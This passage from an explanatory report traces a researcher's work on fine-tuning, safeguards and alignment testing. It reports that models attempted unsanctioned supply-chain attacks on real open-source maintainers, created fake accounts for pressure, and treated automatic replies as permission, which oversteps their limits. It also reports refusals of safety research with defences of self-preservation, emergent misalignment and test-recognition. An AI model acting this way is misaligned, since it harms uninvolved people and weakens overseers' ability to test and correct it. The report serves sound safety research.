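But part of that lead existed before the reversal began. Three of the models were still writing twists in 44% to 69% of their stories, so fine-tuning had neither hidden nor deleted the ability. The paper's appendix states that scores under most methods fell close to zero, which does not match these figures. Only randomisation brought the models down to the control's starting level of 12%, so the two models trained with it give the fairest comparison. After 30 steps, they wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, they reached 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control.

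The samples also seem to have been small. Jain and colleagues do not state how many stories each percentage is based on, but every figure except the 82% is a rounded multiple of one sixteenth. If each model wrote 16 stories, the control's 31% is five stories and the 44% is seven, a difference that could easily be chance. The models' prediction error on stories with twists is better evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Probes also recovered nearly as much information about twists from the fine-tuned models as from the original, at least at the lower learning rate.

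The control also shows that leaving something out of pretraining slows later learning but may not prevent it. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning, a tenth of the length of pretraining, the control wrote twists as often as the other models. Fine-tuning had taught it an ability it had never practised, though presumably one built from other storytelling skills. The UK AI Security Institute later did research on filtering pretraining data.

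### From toy models to safety training

Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning it on an unrelated task. They cite earlier work on realistic models, in which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when users do not intend it.

The claim that fine-tuning "rarely alters" capabilities depends heavily on the learning rate. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the compiled counting model at the highest rate they tried, reverse fine-tuning could not restore the old ability. Another compiled model found the fifth-largest letter in a string by first sorting the letters. Three of the four learning rates damaged its sorting step, including one the paper labels "small". The paper covers only fine-tuning at rates well below pretraining rates, often 10 to 1,000 times lower. Such rates are common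 in practice, but the result does not rule out that more aggressive training could delete capabilities.

The tasks are also much simpler than anything safety training deals with. Counting letters has one right answer and a compact method, whereas helping someone make a weapon draws on knowledge and skills that many other tasks also use. Such an ability could be harder to delete, since deleting it would damage much else, but the experiments do not test this. They show that a change in behaviour is poor evidence that an ability has been deleted, but they do not measure how much of a dangerous ability remains in a particular large model.

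### The same mechanism in a larger model

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of LLaMA 7B, the model Kirk had used to study human feedback. They gave it statements about what was in each of seven boxes, such as "the apple is in box F", and asked for the contents of one box. LLaMA was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%.

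In LLaMA, Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, that could do the task without the model's other heads. The same 72 heads accounted for 88% to 97% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions, while random sets of heads scored about zero. The heads did the same jobs after fine-tuning, mainly tracking the position of the right object. When they took the outputs of an arithmetic model's answer-fetching heads and copied them into LLaMA, LLaMA's accuracy rose to the arithmetic model's level.

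The arithmetic models used about 175 heads for the task, roughly the original set plus many that fine-tuning had added to the circuit. With only the original heads they scored 72% or 73%, so less than half of their 16-point improvement came through the old circuit alone. The extra heads performed the same functions as the old ones, so Prakash and colleagues describe fine-tuning as enhancing a mechanism rather than replacing it. The study covers one task, which LLaMA could already do two times in three, so it cannot show what happens when a model starts with no relevant ability.

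### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same question came up again when developers began training models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to compare models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

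Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. The loss of output diversity that Kirk and colleagues measured in 2023 would have this effect, because extra attempts help less when they are alike. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original model's successes. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school maths questions, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, extended the range of problems it could solve, so fine-tuning can add abilities when the training data demonstrate them.

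Whether one success in 128 attempts counts as having an ability is partly a matter of definition. Jain and colleagues' definition requires the right answer to be readable for every input, so one success in 128 would fall far short of it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct proof given enough attempts, although a few hundred attempts is a realistic number.

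Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the change from fine-tuning can be concentrated in a small share of a model's choices. Reinforcement learning had raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's top choice of next word or word piece wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% alone.

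That looks much like a wrapper, but the trained model still made 4% of the choices in an average answer, or about 250. Using the original model's own top choices at those positions recovered much less. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model what to choose at many points, even if the original model could write nearly everything in between. The mixture also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model.

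*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues say the question is still debated. These experiments used fairly small models and do not show what much longer training does. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that continued scaling and training over many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities.

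### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes, and the models began to behave badly on unrelated subjects as well. This result, known as emergent misalignment, is surprising if fine-tuning makes only small, local changes, since its effects on behaviour might then be expected to stay local too. Most of the effect disappeared when nearly identical code was presented as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the code must have mattered.

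*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no fine-tuning produced rates of up to 45.4%. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning reuses what pretraining built, and explains how a small internal change can have wide effects. But removal was harder than in the counting models, because editing the weights after fine-tuning left the misaligned tendency in place.

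*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the phenomenon more fragile than earlier work had suggested. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, much as reverse fine-tuning revives a lost skill, but most of that speed came from differences in response length in the training data. When the lengths were evened out, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Fast reversal can therefore reflect a superficial feature of the data, so reverse fine-tuning experiments need controls for such features as well as for what the model saw in pretraining.

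Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three competing explanations: a hidden persona that fine-tuning strengthens, the intention or context that the data imply, and properties of the training process itself. It also criticises safety tests that score a model only after fine-tuning, since they cannot distinguish new misbehaviour from misbehaviour the model already had.

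## 2024–2026: Safeguards and alignment testing at the UK AI Security Institute

If fine-tuning often hides abilities without deleting them, developers cannot rely on it alone to make a model safe. Kirk later worked on safeguards and their weaknesses at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Kirk's listed affiliation was University College London in a July 2024 paper and AISI in an August 2025 paper. According to MATS, Kirk worked on safeguards against misuse, particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and then became acting lead of AISI's alignment red-teaming sub-team. The sub-team stress-tests models for tendencies that could lead to people losing control of them.

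### Steering a model without retraining it

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, July 2024), with Kirk as senior author, studies an alternative to fine-tuning. Instead of changing a model's weights, researchers add a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity while it runs. This pushes its behaviour in some direction, such as towards honesty. Earlier studies had mostly reported average effects. This one tested whether the method works on individual inputs and whether it still works when the prompt changes.

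To make a vector, they gave a model multiple-choice questions x, each with one answer that showed the target behaviour (y₊) and one that did not (y₋). They recorded the activity a at one layer L for each answer, then averaged the differences:

v = average of [a_L(x, y₊) − a_L(x, y₋)].

They then added λv to the same layer while the model answered new questions, using seven strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they measured the target answer's lead, which is its raw score minus the other answer's. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits this lead as a function of λ. If each extra unit of λ raises the lead by two points, steerability is 2. A negative slope means the vector shifts the model away from the target answer.

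Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets, most of them about a single trait or behaviour, in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The effect varied widely between inputs for every behaviour, and for several behaviours the vector pushed almost half the inputs the wrong way. The question format caused part of the variation. Although the researchers had randomly assigned the labels A and B to the answers, many vectors worked better when the target answer had a particular label, which differed between datasets. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

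For the out-of-distribution tests, they added instructions to show more or less of the behaviour. Steerability before and after these changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, so behaviours that were easy to steer mostly stayed that way. But rank correlation does not measure changes in strength, and on average the vectors became weaker, particularly in Qwen.

Vectors also transferred somewhat better between prompts that already produced similar behaviour without steering. This is a drawback for a safety tool, since developers usually want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do. The study covers only two models and multiple-choice answers, so it does not show how reliably steering works when a model writes freely. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identified two signs of a reliable vector: the individual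 differences averaged to make it point in similar directions, and the model's activity for the two kinds of answer is clearly separate.

### Removing knowledge before pretraining

Developers who keep a model's weights private can monitor its use and filter what goes in and out. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without those protections and train it further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which Kirk wrote with nine others, tested whether leaving dangerous material out of pretraining protects better than fine-tuning afterwards. The paper opens with a quotation from Jain and colleagues about wrappers, making its connection to Kirk's earlier research explicit.

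Kirk co-wrote two more papers on related problems in 2025. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Zora Che, Stephen Casper, Kirk and colleagues, argues that testers can evaluate a model more rigorously by tampering with it, which means changing its weights or internal activity. Testers who look only at inputs and outputs can miss an ability that fine-tuning has hidden but not removed. O'Brien and colleagues report that Che's team found a method called circuit breaking to be the most tamper-resistant. They also cite the study as one of several in which safeguards failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. The other paper, on services that let customers fine-tune private models, describes fundamental limits to defences that check each data point separately.

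O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured the result with questions on related but harmless knowledge, as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge. Their first filter flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of keywords, and about 92% of pretraining documents passed without further checks. The stricter version removed every flagged document. In the other version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

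They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests, and they resisted deliberate retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data. The result shows that an attack on the filtered models takes more training, but not what a better-funded attacker could do. Kirk's TinyStories control caught up after proportionally far more training, so a much longer attack on the filtered models might succeed too.

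Filtering also cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, reduced this weakness. But no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and information in the prompt. The models were also small and fairly weak, trained only until the unfiltered one answered half of the four-option proxy questions correctly. The experiments therefore do not show how well filtering would work in a much more capable model, which might infer some of the missing knowledge.

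Kirk also co-authored *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which sets out 16 research problems, from training data to monitoring after release. According to FAR.AI's page on Kirk, the paper argues that open weights alone are not enough for progress and that researchers must also share their methods and evaluations.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AISI's red team, which had published mainly on misuse and security, released its first alignment tests in November 2025. An alignment test has to show what a model would do when it has the chance to misbehave, rather than what it is able to do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research inside an AI company. A model could do this by quietly doing poor work on a system meant to monitor or correct its successors.

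The researchers tested GPT-5 and three Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant in a simulated company. A second language model played the human users and made up the results of any tools the tested model used. It could also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. The researchers varied the purpose and method of the research, whether the tested model worked alone, and whether the work would change that model or a different one.

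The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few conversations, but they reviewed a subset by hand and judged all of those to be false alarms. Without a real example of sabotage, they had little way to check how much the judge was missing. A model might also sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, usually because of the purpose of the research. In some refusals, they defended a model's self-preservation as valid in certain circumstances. Telling a model that the research would change it did not affect refusals overall. Sonnet 4.5 also refused, outside the tests, to format some text for the study because the study involved deception. The models refused openly, so this was not sabotage, but it could still slow down safety research.

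The hardest problem was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Souly and colleagues separated two possible causes, an artificial-looking environment and a suspicious task. To isolate the first, they reran tasks from AISI's own use of a coding assistant in the simulation. The best of the three Claude models told real records from simulated ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high.

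Souly and colleagues argue that this second kind of awareness may be unavoidable, and that it matters less if the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use. That is reasonable, but until someone gives models such work, it is hard to verify that the suspicion would be the same.

How often a model mentions that it might be in a test is also a poor measure of whether it can recognise one. When reasoning before answering, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36%, but Opus was slightly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly.

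### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI discovered that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI runs these tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated.

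*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, with Kirk as last author) examined why. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

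With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. Yet even with all 16 clarifications, it carried on with the attack, or at least prepared for it, in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm someone. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this contradiction between answers and actions remained clear in just three models.

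Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This idea is close to Kirk's earlier research, but none of the three AISI reports on alignment testing cites that work, so the connection is an inference. Their explanation is also tentative, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

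The researchers also propose that Mythos 5 engages in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of simulation in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers use such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would have supported both conclusions, so this is good evidence of bias, though it comes mainly from the model's answers to questions rather than from its reasoning during the attack.

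### How common is the behaviour?

AISI also built a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios. In each, a model faces a difficult cybersecurity challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and the internet appears to be available by accident. Järviniemi and colleagues report these results for eight models:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
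|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage, mostly because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go further. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when they exceeded the length the model could handle.

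The rates also depend on how clearly the instructions set limits. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had behaved worst and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the problem in these scenarios therefore came from how the model handled unclear limits, though the four remaining attacks broke an explicit rule.

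In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The reply was always the same automatic message to proceed using its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. A person might also read that reply as approval, but GPT-6 Astra sometimes went ahead even after noting that the message was automatic.

### Models that recognise a test

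These results could be too high or too low, because a model may attack more freely than it would in real life if it believes its targets are simulated, or behave unusually well if it suspects a test of its alignment. In 89% of runs in the broader test, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate the real danger. Some of its evidence was wrong, as when it judged a 64-character code to be fake because it had counted 63 characters.

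The newer Claude models have the opposite problem. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. Its successors attacked far less but suspected such a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because models sometimes say this in real use too.

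Kirk's 2021 survey argued that people could audit a fixed system once and then rely on it. That argument is weaker because the system may behave differently when it recognises the audit.

Fine-tuning may contribute to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. Kirk and R. Bharadwaj traced how this ability emerged during the training of OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from different stages. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which cites their work, found that training after pretraining progressively sharpened the model's internal distinction between tests and real use. The model's outputs revealed only part of that distinction.

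In comments on an AI alignment forum, Kirk has doubted that testers can solve the problem by telling a model what to believe. A model told that humans will review its work may take the warning as a bluff or as a sign of a test. Kirk wants researchers to compare ways of changing a model's beliefs and find out which ones work. He also favours measuring awareness with every reasonable method, because nobody yet knows which ones overestimate it and which underestimate it.
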